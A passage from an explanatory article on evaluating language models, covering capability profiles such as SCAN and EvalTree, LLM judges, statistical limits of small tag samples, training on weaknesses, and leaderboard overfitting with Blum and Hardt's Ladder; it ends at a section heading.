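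Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) reply in *Beyond Arrow* that Arrow's theorem allows for any set of rankings, while real measurements often follow a pattern. Sometimes the models can be placed along a line, such as from small and fast to large and accurate, where each measure has a best point and ranks models lower the further they are from it. A majority vote among the measures then gives a consistent order.

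Gordienko and colleagues looked for this pattern in MMLU results that included accuracy, response time and answer length. It held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 (41%) of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tried. Without this pattern, the votes can go in a circle. On the formal logic questions, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. Even a consistent ranking may not suit a buyer who cares much more about accuracy than about short answers.

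### When one ranking is enough

One ranking is enough if the buyer would choose the same model under any plausible weights. If A scored 80 in coding and 75 in writing, it would beat B at any mix of the two. Otherwise, the buyer can calculate the mix at which the order reverses and compare it with their own. In the original example, A leads by 6.8 points at 70% coding, so it is a fairly safe choice. At 55% it leads by only 0.2, so the buyer might as well choose the cheaper model. The buyer needs separate scores for each kind of work to calculate this, and if the leaderboard doesn't publish them, they need a capability profile from another source.

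A single ranking is also good enough for choosing five models to try, since an error of a few places does little harm. It is less useful to a company whose customers are very different from the voters. A service for pensioners, for instance, has little reason to trust a ranking based mainly on the votes of young programmers.

Many buyers don't know their mix of work. They can find out by sorting a few hundred recent requests by type, then use each type's share as its weight. If mistakes on a rare type could cause serious harm, that type should have its own minimum score, because its small share would give it little weight.

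## How to build an evaluation that reports strengths and weaknesses

A capability profile needs a test with enough questions of every type it reports on. A test meant only to rank models needs far fewer, because all its questions count towards the same score. Wang, Gu and colleagues argued in *From Rankings to Insights* (2025) that evaluators should produce profiles instead of trying to reproduce human rankings, and built a tool called Feedbacker to produce them. They revised the paper in October 2025 and renamed it *SCAN* (Structured Capability Assessment and Navigation). The final version appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a conference on language technology.

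### The argument against copying human rankings

Arena's votes come in too slowly for a developer who wants to check a model during training. Researchers therefore built automatic benchmarks, in which an LLM judge grades answers to a small set of requests (80 in MT-Bench, 500 in Arena-Hard and 40 in Auto-Arena). They aimed to match Arena's ranking closely. On the project page for the first version, Wang and colleagues call the attempt to replicate human rankings "flawed".

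One criticism of benchmarks designed to match Arena's ranking is that this goal leads to the wrong kind of test. A benchmark can come close to Arena's order with a few hundred mainstream requests, so its makers have no reason to include rare ones or to label requests by type. If a skill appears in 1% of requests, a random sample of 40 has a two-in-three chance of missing it. Even if the skill appears, nobody can learn much from one answer.

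This shows that matching Arena isn't enough, but it doesn't show that matching Arena is a mistake, because a benchmark could match Arena's order and also label its questions. Wang and colleagues still use human preferences and rankings themselves. They test their judge by how often it agrees with people, they publish an overall ranking, and their software defines a weakness as a low rank on one type of request. The revision makes the milder case that existing benchmarks lack detail and SCAN supplies it. That is easier to defend, and the method doesn't depend on the stronger claim.

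### Sorting requests into a tree

Feedbacker starts from real user requests that Arena had released for a public competition. The researchers first draw a small tree by hand for each of six domains: writing, role-play, knowledge, coding, mathematics and reasoning. The coding tree, for instance, includes ways to classify a request, such as by task, technical field and programming language. GPT-4o then gives each request descriptive tags, which produces a large, messy pool of tags.

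The next job is to put every tag in its place. Showing a model the whole tree and asking where a tag belongs works badly once the tree is large, so the software goes down one level at a time. At each level, a language model chooses among three options:

- The tag already exists, perhaps under another name, and the software discards it.
- The tag is a sibling of the tags at this level, and the software adds it there.
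- The tag belongs under one of them, and the software moves down to that tag's children and asks again.

Suppose the new tag is "XML", a language for marking up documents, and the tree has Python, Java and markup languages under "programming languages". XML belongs under markup languages. If HTML and Markdown are already there, XML becomes their sibling. The model only has to compare XML with a handful of tags, however big the tree gets.

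The model then tidies each level. It splits tags that combine two ideas, so "science fiction fanfiction" becomes "science fiction" and "fanfiction". It merges duplicates, moves tags under a better parent on the same level, and deletes any it classifies as very rare. Simple rules then remove a layer if a parent has only one child. They also limit the tree to four layers, except for deeper tags that have at least five children.

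Working one level at a time means that the tidying step compares only tags that share a level, so it can't correct a tag that the model has put in the wrong branch. Deleting rare tags is also in tension with the complaint that other benchmarks neglect rare requests, since a language model decides what counts as rare.

The labelling can also go wrong. In the initial tagging, GPT-4o checks the domains in a fixed order, starting with writing, and stops at the first match. A request to improve the manual for a Python library could therefore be labelled as writing without being checked for coding. A later prompt also sorts requests into domains. Its only worked example labels a question about writing an essay introduction as role-play, which looks like a plain mistake. Anyone reusing the method should read a few hundred labels before trusting them.

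A tree built from requests also covers only what people asked for. Fang, Wo and colleagues instead start with a list of 14 domains and 91 subskills drawn from human cognitive science. Evaluators can use such a list to find skills that no benchmark tests, though a buyer may find it harder to connect a cognitive skill with a job. EvalTree, a tool from around the same time as Feedbacker, groups an existing benchmark's questions by the skills they require.

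### Writing the test requests

Many tags have too few real requests to support a score, and models may have trained on the ones that exist. Wang and colleagues therefore generate new requests from real ones. QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, first labels real requests by domain, tag and quality. It keeps those that meet at least four of seven quality criteria, such as clarity and completeness, which left about 31,000 requests.

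To write a new request, the software picks one of these as a reference and three others as sources of detail. A language model works people, objects or settings from the three sources into a request that fits the reference's tags. If none of the details suit, it discards that combination. One resulting request in the reasoning domain describes a teacher who locks a book in a drawer and puts the key in a box. The teacher moves the box around the school, then a janitor does the same, and the model being tested has to say where the book and the key have ended up.

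Three models from different companies share the writing, and three others check the tags and quality, so that no single model's tendencies shape the whole test. The final set has 3,343 requests and 2,082 tags, with at least 19 requests per tag.

| Domain | Requests | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1,108 | 594 |
| Role-play | 470 | 429 |
| Knowledge | 540 | 315 |
| Coding | 636 | 369 |
| Mathematics | 344 | 189 |
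| Reasoning | 245 | 186 |

These numbers are possible only because each request counts towards many tags. Since every tag has at least 19 requests, the average request must have about 12 tags or more. A request about XML, for example, also counts towards markup languages, programming languages and its task type. The test therefore provides far less evidence than 2,082 independent scores would.

Five people with postgraduate degrees compared generated requests with real ones. Each saw the same 20 pairs, which gives 100 judgments.

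| | Generated better | Real better | Both good | Both poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 49 | 9 | 37 | 5 |
| Realism | 27 | 21 | 47 | 5 |

The result on quality is encouraging. On realism, two of the five raters favored the real requests and the other three leaned towards the generated ones. But the check used only 20 pairs, about three per domain, so it can't show whether the generated requests for bioengineering or Lua programming are any good. It also compared requests one pair at a time, so it can't show whether the full set has the right mix. Even if each request is believable, the set could have too many elaborate requests and too few of the short, careless messages that people send.

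*SciCustom* (2026) uses questions from existing benchmarks instead of synthetic requests. Given a user's description of what they need, it has several models vote on which pieces of scientific knowledge are relevant, then retrieves matching questions. In chemistry and healthcare, this revealed differences between models that the standard benchmarks did not show. Existing questions come with answer keys, which is an advantage in science, but models are more likely to have already seen them.

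### Grading each answer on its own

A judge can grade answers pairwise, by picking the better of two, or pointwise, by scoring one answer on its own. Pairwise grading is usually more accurate, because the differences between two answers show the judge what to look for. In one example, a user asked for a single web document that explains, with a diagram, how to jump-start a car. One answer contained the diagram, and the other pointed to an image file that the user would have to supply. A judge who saw only the second answer might not notice that the diagram was missing.

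Wang and colleagues try to get the benefit of comparison without comparing every pair of models. Their method has these steps:

1. Three models answer the request.
2. The judge compares the three answers and turns their differences into criteria, normally between three and nine.
3. The judge gives each criterion a weight, and the weights add up to 100.
4. The judge scores each new answer alone, using the same criteria every time.

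If the criteria have weights w and an answer gets scores s, its total is

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ

With scores from 1 to 3, the total runs from 100 to 300. For the jump-start request, the judge might give a weight of 40 to having everything in one document, 35 to correct steps and 25 to clarity. An answer that scores 1, 3 and 3 gets 40 + 105 + 75 = 220. An answer that scores 3, 3 and 2 gets 120 + 105 + 50 = 275. The individual scores may be more useful to an engineer than the total, since they show that the first answer lost points for the missing diagram.

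The method was tested on 636 pairs of answers. For each pair, the original Arena voter and two graduate annotators chose the better answer by majority. The table gives the first version's results with QwQ-32B as the judge.

| Grading method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Pointwise, no criteria | 61.2% |
| Pointwise, criteria from the request alone | 66.9% |
| Pointwise, criteria from three answers by one model | 67.9% |
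| Pointwise, criteria from answers by three models | 74.5% |
| The same, with a graded example answer for reference | 83.2% |
| Pairwise | 81.8% |

Comparing answers from different models helped much more than comparing several answers from one model, which supports the idea behind the method. In mathematics, however, the criteria from three models did not help (75%, against 77% without criteria), perhaps because an answer's correctness matters more there than anything a comparison would reveal.

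The results suggest that Wang and colleagues' method roughly matches pairwise grading and clearly beats plain scoring. They claimed it was more accurate than pairwise grading, but it led by only nine pairs out of 636, which is too few to support the claim. On RMB, a larger public collection of human choices, their method reached 73.9% and pairwise grading 74.3%. The example answer added almost nine points on the researchers' own pairs but less than half a point on RMB. In the revision, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, agreement rose from 0.60 to 0.75.

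That rise matters a great deal for a profile with few requests per tag. Suppose people prefer model A's answer to model B's 70% of the time, and the judge's mistakes are random. A judge who agrees with people 75% of the time will pick A in

0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 60%

of cases. With a judge at 60%, A's share falls to 54%. The weaker judge shrinks a 20-point lead over an even split to four points and the better one shrinks it to ten, so an evaluator with the weaker judge needs about six times as many requests to detect the same difference.

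Pointwise grading also takes fewer calls to the judge when there are many models. Comparing every pair among n models takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons per request, while pointwise grading takes n grades. The table shows the number of judge calls for all 3,343 requests, including one call per request to write the criteria and one to grade the example answer.

| Models | Pairwise calls | Pointwise calls |
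|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33,430 | 23,401 |
| 21 | 702,030 | 76,889 |
| 50 | 4,095,175 | 173,836 |

The saving is modest with five models but grows as more are added, because the criteria stay fixed. A 22nd model would need 3,343 new gradings, while comparing it with each of the other 21 would take 70,203 comparisons. An evaluator could also save money by comparing only some of the pairs, as Arena does, or by comparing each model with one fixed opponent. But when Wang and colleagues calculated a win rate from only 19 requests, it was much less reliable than their scores.

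Criteria drawn from the differences among three answers can miss a flaw that all three share. If they all leave out the same safety warning, the judge may never check for one. Other researchers train the judge to choose the criteria. *SaMer*, for example, learned from human preferences in many scenarios which qualities matter for each kind of request.

### The profile of GPT-OSS

The revision ranks 21 models and gives more detail on GPT-OSS, a pair of OpenAI models that anyone can download. The table compares the smaller one, GPT-OSS-20B, with GPT-4o, which ranked next to it overall.

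| Domain | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 196.2 (12th) | 225.9 (8th) |
| Role-play | 176.1 (13th) | 234.4 (6th) |
| Knowledge | 230.8 (7th) | 219.3 (10th) |
| Coding | 251.6 (2nd) | 202.0 (10th) |
| Mathematics | 225.3 (4th) | 171.8 (11th) |
| Reasoning | 212.9 (8th) | 210.5 (9th) |
| Overall | 213.7 (10th) | 214.8 (9th) |

GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-20B are one point apart overall, but GPT-4o leads by 58 points in role-play and GPT-OSS-20B leads by 50 in coding. Someone choosing between them for a programming tool learns much more from the domain scores than from their overall ranks of ninth and tenth. Each domain gap is based on hundreds of requests, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance in which requests were chosen.

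Even the ranking of the two models depends on how the domains are weighted, as it does on an ordinary leaderboard. The overall score is an average over all requests, a third of which concern writing, so writing makes up a third of the score. If the six domains counted equally, GPT-OSS-20B would lead 215.5 to 210.7.

SCAN's software reports a strength or weakness when a model's rank on one type of request differs from its overall rank by more than five places. For GPT-OSS-20B, it reports coding (eight places better) and mathematics (six places better) but not role-play, which is only three places worse. Yet in role-play GPT-OSS-20B scores 49 points less than the tenth-place model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the models in 11th to 15th place are all within seven points of one another. Role-play is arguably GPT-OSS-20B's clearest weakness, and a rule based on points instead of ranks would have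 reported it.

GPT-OSS ranks first in computer science and 11th in bioengineering. A biotechnology company that saw only the first result, or an average of the two, might choose the wrong model. The bioengineering rank gives OpenAI's engineers a reason to read the model's answers in that field, but it doesn't show whether the model got facts wrong, skipped steps or wrote too little. Scores on individual criteria would help with that, but they are harder to add up because every request has its own criteria.

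Another part of the software uses a language model to turn the ranks into a written summary. For Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, the summary mentions trouble with the programming languages Swift, Batch and Lua. The summary is easy to read, but it restates low ranks without explaining them, and its wording is equally confident whether a rank is reliable or due to chance.

### How much 19 requests can show

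The table shows the standard 95% interval for a model that passes about half of the requests of a given type. It uses pass rates because they make the uncertainty easy to see, although SCAN's scores are not simple passes and fails.

| Requests | Interval at a 50% pass rate |
|---|---|
| 19 | ±22 points |
| 50 | ±14 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 245 (all of reasoning) | ±6 points |
| 1,108 (all of writing) | ±3 points |

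A model that passes about half of 19 requests could have a true pass rate anywhere from 28% to 72%. The SCAN scores are probably somewhat more precise than this, because graded scores carry more information than passes and fails. Two models are also easier to compare when they face the same requests, since a hard request tends to lower both scores. The margins of error are still wide on the narrowest tags.

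Wang and colleagues chose 19 after an experiment in which they took tags with more than 32 requests, repeatedly drew smaller samples and ranked 17 models on each. With 19 requests, the rankings had an average consistency above 0.9, where 1 means the same order. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the models ranged from some of the best of early 2025 to very small ones, and almost any test would put most of them in the right order. The samples also overlapped. When a tag has 33 requests, two random samples of 19 share about 11.

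A second experiment in the first version comes closer to what a buyer or developer needs. For three pairs of similar models, the researchers measured how often 19 requests from a tag gave the same winner as all the requests for that tag. They used only tags with more than 100 requests.

| Pair | Average agreement | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max and Doubao 1.5 Pro | 81.5% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B | 89.4% | 55% |
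| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | 81.7% | 35% |

For two of the three pairs, a sample of 19 requests gave the wrong winner nearly a fifth of the time, and for some tags it did no better than chance. When a tag has few requests, the order of two similar models is therefore at most weak evidence of which is better on that tag.

The number of tags makes the problem worse. A model with no strengths or weaknesses, which passes half of the requests of every type in the long run, will still pass 15 or more out of 19 requests about 1% of the time, and four or fewer just as often. If all 2,082 tags had only the minimum of 19 requests, about 20 tags would have a pass rate of at least 79% and another 20 would have 21% or less. A developer who sorted this profile from worst to best would see about 20 false weaknesses at the top. Overlap between tags doesn't change the expected number, but it makes the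 flukes cluster, so several related tags can look bad because of the same few requests.

One strict remedy is to divide the usual 5% error rate by the number of tags. A model that normally passes half its requests would then have to pass all 19 or none for the result to count as unusual. This would prevent nearly all false alarms but also hide most real weaknesses.

With 17 models and thousands of tags, some model will rank first for some tag by luck. In the first version, GPT-4o ranked sixth overall but first for XML, and Wang and colleagues suggested that OpenAI might have optimised it for XML in particular. But GPT-4o ranked only fifth for markup languages as a whole, which gives its XML result little support. The five-place difference between its overall and XML ranks also wouldn't meet the revision's threshold of more than five.

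The evidence is stronger for Gemma-3-4B. It ranked ninth overall but 16th of 17 in geometric drawing, 14th in mathematics, which had 344 requests, and seven places below its overall rank in algebra. SCAN's software also measures how much a model's rank varies among the subtypes of a category. Gemma's ranks within algebra had a standard deviation of only about half a place, so the weakness seems to extend across algebra. A developer can take a finding seriously when a broad category and its parts agree, though the agreement is slightly weaker evidence because they share requests.

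The best check is to write new requests for the types that look unusual. A developer could generate 100 new requests for each of the ten worst tags. These 1,000 requests would be less than a third of the size of the original test, and would narrow intervals of up to ±22 points to about ±10. Real weaknesses should persist, while most scores that were low by chance would move back towards the model's average. Some of the weaknesses will surely turn out to be real, since Jung and colleagues also found large changes of rank between categories with human judges.

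### Where the judge and the requests can mislead

More requests reduce random errors but do not correct a judge's consistent preference for one model's style. In the first version, QwQ-32B was both the judge and a competitor. It came third of 17 overall, less than two points behind the leader on a scale that goes up to 500, and first in knowledge. Those results may be accurate, but judge models tend to favour their own answers, and neither the ranking nor the average agreement with people can rule out that bias here.

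GPT-4o had even more roles. It tagged requests for the tree, wrote some of the test requests, supplied one of the three answers used to develop the criteria, wrote the example answer and was itself evaluated. Using several models for some of these jobs reduces any one model's influence but doesn't remove it. An evaluator can check for favouritism by having a judge from another company regrade a sample, or by asking people to grade a few hundred answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the judge scores one model higher than people do, but not the others, the profile needs correcting.

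Leaks of test requests into training data are a smaller worry for now. Wang and colleagues searched training text for the requests and found matches for 1.41% of them by comparing strings of characters and 0.21% by comparing meaning, but such a search covers only text that researchers can obtain. The tree, requests and criteria are also now public in the *SCAN* code repository, so developers may train on them.

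Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their six-domain framework handles only text and doesn't cover safety, honesty, factual accuracy, invented facts or fairness. A high score in knowledge therefore doesn't mean a model's claims are reliable. The judge has no answer key, so a fluent answer that gives a wrong dosage may score well if the judge can't recognize the error.

The researchers say others could add these qualities as new domains. That seems feasible for factual accuracy, which can be tested with questions whose answers are known. Honesty would be harder, because an evaluator has to find out whether the model asserts things it has reason to doubt, and a tree of request types doesn't help much with that.

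### A smaller profile for one job

Most buyers don't need 2,082 tags. The insurer that wants summaries of claims letters could draw its own tree of perhaps 20 types, such as injury claims, handwritten letters and letters that mention several policies. At 100 requests per type, it would need 2,000 in total, and each pass rate would have a margin of error of about 10 points. If it gives every result equal weight, it should expect about one of the 20 types to look unusual by chance.

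Real letters would be better than generated ones if the insurer has enough of them and is allowed to use them. Generated letters are most useful for rare types, and someone who handles claims should read a sample of each type. Some criteria don't need a language model. A short program can check whether a summary contains the policy number, which leaves the judge to assess whether it is clear and complete.

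The insurer can use such a profile to choose another model for handwritten letters or to send them to a person. A developer has to improve the model itself, so a list of weaknesses helps only if it leads to better training. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could use a profile to adjust the mix of training data, but neither the main experiments nor the appendices test this.

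## How to use feedback to improve a model without overfitting to it

A developer can act on a capability profile by training the model on its weakest areas. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that this worked better than general training on two benchmarks, but later experiments have had more mixed results. Studying a test this closely also risks improving the model mainly on that test.

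### Training on weak branches

EvalTree starts from an existing benchmark and a record of which questions a model answered correctly. It sorts the questions into a tree of skills in four steps:

1. A language model reads each question with its solution and writes a phrase describing the skill it requires.
2. A second model turns each phrase into a list of numbers, so that similar skills get similar lists.
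3. A clustering program divides the questions into two to ten groups, choosing the number that separates them best. It then divides each group again in the same way.
4. Starting from the single questions and moving up, a language model describes each group by summarising the skills within it.

SCAN's tree begins with an outline drawn by hand, but this one comes entirely from the questions.

The software then runs a statistical test on each branch to see whether the model's accuracy is clearly below a threshold the developer chooses. Suppose the threshold is 40%. A model that answers 40% of such questions correctly in the long run would get three or fewer right out of 20 about 1.6% of the time, and four or fewer 5.1% of the time. With the usual 5% cut-off, a branch of 20 questions counts as weak if the model gets three right, but not if it gets four. A branch of five questions can never count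 as weak, because a model at the threshold would get all five wrong 8% of the time.

The profile includes a weak branch only if all its larger sub-branches are weak too. If a model does badly in algebra overall but well in basic arithmetic, the software checks the sub-branches and may report abstract algebra instead. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of branches they test, so some reported weaknesses may be due to chance, as with SCAN's narrow tags.

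EvalTree tested its diagnosis on invented results for an imaginary model with ten known weaknesses. In one such test, an average of 71% of the questions under each weakness it reported belonged to a known weakness, compared with 48% and 35% for two earlier methods. The earlier methods missed fewer of the known weaknesses, but only because their descriptions were so broad.

The training experiment used MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. Zeng and colleagues tested a small model for weaknesses on part of each benchmark and kept the rest (1,000 and 400 questions) for the final test. GPT-4o mini wrote and answered 128 new questions aimed at those weaknesses, and the small models then trained on these examples. The table also shows results for a different clustering program in step 3.

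| | MATH | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 29.2% |
| After training, usual tree | 52.4% (±0.3) | 36.9% (±0.3) |
| After training, other clustering program | 52.9% (±0.7) | 33.4% (±0.4) |

Some of this improvement would have come from any 128 examples, since the small model was learning from a stronger one. The fair comparison is with 128 examples written for mathematics in general. Zeng and colleagues report that the gain on MATH was 2.5 times as large with targeted examples as with general ones, which puts the gain from general examples at about 1.5 points. Targeting therefore added about 2.2 points, or 22 of the 1,000 test questions. The standard errors in the table cover variation between five training runs but not luck in the choice of test questions, so they understate the uncertainty in this benefit.

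The gain can also depend on how the tree is built. On DS-1000, changing the clustering program cut the gain from 7.7 points to 4.2, while on MATH it made little difference. A developer has no obvious way to know beforehand which tree will give better guidance.

A model's low ranking on one branch may also reflect a fault in the test. When Zeng and colleagues built a tree from Arena votes, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a branch about communication in sensitive contexts. Many of the requests there were toxic. When only one of the two answers was toxic, voters on this branch chose it 87% of the time, compared with 51% across all the Arena data. The branch's figure seems to come from just 38 comparisons, but the gap is still large. A developer who trained GPT-4 to do better on this branch would have taught it to comply with toxic requests.

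### Targeted and random practice

In *STAT*, a stronger teacher model lists the skills a task needs and records how often a student model fails to apply each one. The teacher then gives more weight to existing examples of the missing skills or writes new examples. This improved results on MATH by up to 7.5%, while ordinary training helped only a little. The 7.5% figure is the best of many results, so the typical gain was smaller.

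*Learn from Weaknesses* (2026) applies the idea to agents that operate computer programs. Each of two agents improved more when its training data came from its own failures than when it came from another agent's. This suggests that a profile of one model is a poor guide to training another. More rounds of diagnosis and training did not always help. In the tests with a spreadsheet program and a code editor, performance rose for a few rounds and then fell.

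To isolate the effect of targeting, an experiment has to hold the amount of training constant. *CRAFT* (2026) is a good example. It compares its targeted method with EvalTree and random selection, with 1,000 training examples for each and the same teacher and training settings throughout.

*IndustryLLM* (2026), on a model for industrial purchasing, made such a comparison with 25,000 examples. To find weaknesses, the developers had the model answer each question eight times, dropped the best and worst answers, and averaged the scores of the rest. They then trained one copy of a small model on questions with low averages, another on random questions, and a third on documents alone. The copy trained on low-scoring questions beat the documents-only copy 54.6% of the time, but beat the random-question copy only 51.6% of the time. On a finer measure, the probability the model gave to correct answers,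 random questions accounted for about 87% of the total gain.

The size of the training set may explain much of the difference from EvalTree. Suppose a fifth of all questions touch on a model's weaknesses. A random set of 128 questions would contain about 26 of them, while a random set of 25,000 would contain about 5,000, which may already be enough practice. If so, targeting is most useful when good examples are scarce or expensive. The two experiments also differ in their subjects, models and measures, so this is only a plausible explanation.

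### Studies of people using feedback

Feedback can also help people find a model's faults before anyone retrains it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method borrowed from software testing. Its users take a list of language skills, such as handling negation or names, and write up to three kinds of test for each. The simplest uses easy examples with known answers. Another changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the city in an airline review, and checks that the model's verdict stays the same. The last makes a change with a predictable effect, such as adding an insult to a review, which should not make the verdict more positive.

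These tests found faults that were not visible in ordinary scores. BERT, a language model trained to judge whether film reviews were positive, was right on 91.5% of the reviews that contained a negation. But it misjudged 84.8% of simple test sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Commercial products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon misjudged at least 90% of them. A developer can act on that finding, for instance by adding such sentences to the training data.

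The researchers then asked 18 people with some training in the field to test a model for two hours, in three groups of six. "Serious bugs" in the table are those participants rated at least 3 out of 5 for severity.

| Help given | Tests written per person | Serious bugs found per person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| List of skills | 10.2 | 5.5 |
| List of skills and software for generating examples | 13.5 | 6.2 |

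Most of the benefit came from the list, which takes almost no effort to use. Participants rated their own bugs, but another person's ratings gave nearly identical totals. In a separate five-hour session, the team behind Microsoft's product thought of about 30 tests and had time to build about 20. They found many new bugs, though they had already tested the product heavily. That session had no comparison group, and the team had help turning its ideas into working tests from Ribeiro, who worked at Microsoft's research arm, and colleagues. People found more bugs in both studies, but neither study tested whether fixing them made a better model.

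The evidence for a customised leaderboard is weaker. Mishra and Arunkumar (2021), in *How Robust are Model Rankings*, built a tool that lets users give more weight to difficult questions, such as those unlike anything in a model's training data. In a study of 32 experts from nine companies, the tool reportedly reduced the effort of developing and testing a model before release by 41% on average. That figure comes from a form the participants filled in, mostly rating cost, time and computing needs from 1 to 10, once for ordinary leaderboards and once for the tool, and not from measurements of effort. A fall from 5 to 3 on that scale is 40%, but it doesn't correspond to any particular number of hours. The demonstration also used film reviews, while the participants' fields included robotic surgery and manufacturing. At most, the study shows that the experts liked the tool and expected it to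 save work.

### Error analysis by hand

A small team can learn a lot by reading failures. Reiter's *Future of NLG evaluation* argues for studying a small number of items carefully, partly because the insights can stay useful after new models have made the scores obsolete. For example, suppose the insurer's model has summarised 1,000 claims letters and the grader has failed 120 of the summaries.

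1. Sample. Draw 100 of the failures at random, since the most striking ones may be rare. Add a few dozen summaries that passed, in case the grader is too lenient.
2. Name the causes. Read each letter and summary, and write down what went wrong in plain words. Once the same descriptions keep coming up, turn them into a short list of causes and go through the sample again. If two people do this separately, their disagreements show which causes need a clearer definition.
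3. Count. Suppose the policy number is missing in 38 cases, the summary merges two claims in 24, a date is wrong in 15, the grader was mistaken in 13, and ten have other causes.
4. Fix one cause at a time, starting where frequency and harm together are greatest.
5. Retest on letters that nobody used in the earlier steps.

The number of failures of each type limits how much fixing that type can raise the pass rate. If 38% of the 120 failures lack a policy number, correcting all 46 or so would raise the pass rate from 88% to about 92.6%, or less if some of those summaries have other faults. The best fix may be a short program that copies the policy number from the insurer's records, rather than training, and fixing the 13 mistaken grades requires a better grader.

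*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) automates much of this procedure, giving more new examples to causes with more observed failures. It warns that training only on examples of the correct behaviour can teach a model to apply a fix where it doesn't belong. For example, if every training letter has a policy number, the model may learn to invent one when a letter has none. The training set should therefore include letters without a policy number, and letters where another number looks like one.

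Retesting only the failed letters would be misleading. If a model gets some letters right half the time, about half of its failures on those letters will disappear on a second run even if nothing has changed. A fair retest runs the old and new versions on the same fresh letters.

### What a test gives away

The main objection to detailed feedback is that it reveals more about the test. An overall score on 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible values, so it carries at most about 10 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A profile with separate scores for 20 branches of 50 questions each can carry up to 113 bits. A list of which questions the model got right can carry 1,000 bits, and if the questions are true-or-false, that list reveals the entire answer key.

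Even overall scores can reveal an answer key if there are enough of them. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competitions like Kaggle's, where teams can submit answers repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The attacker submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers and keeps the sets that score above 50%. For each question, the attacker then submits whichever answer most of those sets gave. Each of those sets matches the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages.

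With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random submissions, the final set of answers should get about 61% right on the public leaderboard, but it would get only about half right on any other questions. Few developers submit random guesses, but one who tries hundreds of small changes and keeps whatever raises the score is doing something similar.

### How the Ladder limits feedback

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to release a new score only when it beats the developer's previous best by more than a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats that previous best. The leaderboard also rounds each new score it releases to a multiple of the margin. The table shows six submissions with a margin of one point.

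| Submission | Score on the hidden questions | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.7 | 80 |
| 2 | 80.4 | 80 |
| 3 | 80.9 | 80 |
| 4 | 81.3 | 81 |
| 5 | 81.8 | 81 |
| 6 | 82.2 | 82 |

The developer can't tell whether submission 3 was better or worse than submission 2, so they can't combine small advantages from both. With a margin of one point, the published score can rise at most about 100 times, however many models the developer submits, which limits how much anyone can learn about the hidden questions.

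Blum and Hardt define the leaderboard's error as the largest gap, at any point, between the published score and the true score of the best model so far. For k submissions and n questions, they prove that with a suitable margin this error is very likely to be no larger than

constant × (log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

On an ordinary leaderboard with k submissions and n test questions, the attack can produce an error that grows in proportion to √(k/n). Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 on a test of 4,000 questions multiplies √(k/n) by ten but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 13%. No method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than √(log(k)/n). The Ladder's bound shrinks more slowly than that, so a better method may exist.

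The guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. With 4,000 questions, 1,000 submissions and 95% confidence, Blum and Hardt's full formula only bounds the published score to within about 22 points of the true score, even with the best choice of margin. This is the worst case over every possible strategy. When they simulated a version of the attack adapted to the Ladder, the actual error was small.

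The simulation used a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. It compares the new model with the previous best question by question and requires an improvement of more than one standard error. If two models differ on 10% of 4,000 questions, the margin is about half a point. Blum and Hardt also applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, and it hardly changed the ranking. Because there had been little overfitting in that competition, the test shows that the Ladder did no harm but doesn't show that it was needed.

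A developer with several accounts can get around the limit by collecting separate feedback through each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of questions needed to keep the error below ε grows roughly as M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts. Ten accounts therefore require about ten times as many questions as one.

### Diagnose on one set, confirm on another

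The Ladder protects a test by revealing very little about the results, but a capability profile has to reveal a lot to be useful. A developer can get both benefits by using separate sets of questions. Engineers can read every failure on the diagnosis set, build trees and write similar training examples. They look only at the overall result on the held-out set, and only when they have a version that might be worth releasing.

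Suppose the pass rate rises from 70% to 78% on the diagnosis set and from 70% to 73% on the held-out set. The best estimate of the real improvement is three points. The other five probably come from fitting the diagnosis questions, though some of the difference could be chance if the sets are small.

The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a strict version of this rule for a model that reads text in images. Its developers divide the material by source so that near-copies of the same page can't end up on both sides of the split. They keep the validation sources out of the error analysis, the training data and the material used to generate new examples. After training on the errors, they test the model on a fixed set of hard cases and check that it hasn't become worse at other things. Repeating that check after every round would also catch the kind of decline seen in *Learn from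 Weaknesses*.

A developer can sometimes test many models on the same held-out set without overfitting to it. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,050 questions are enough to measure one model to within three points with 95% confidence. About 5,900 are enough to measure all 1,000 models in a group to that accuracy, if the developer chose them in advance. The guarantee fails when the developer uses each score to decide what to try next, because the later models then depend on the held-out questions. If engineers read the held-out failures and train on what they learn, those questions become part of the diagnosis set, and the developer needs new held-out questions.

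Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is sometimes milder than it could be in theory because some developers use the held-out set only to check whether a new version is clearly better than the last. These developers are, in effect, following the Ladder. A team can adopt this policy without special software by deciding how much better a new version must score before looking at the result.

The insurer could divide 2,000 graded letters into 1,000 for diagnosis and two sets of 500 for confirming the first two releases. At a pass rate near 88%, each set of 500 measures the rate to within about three points, which is enough to confirm a large improvement but not a gain of one point.

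### Who gets the detailed feedback

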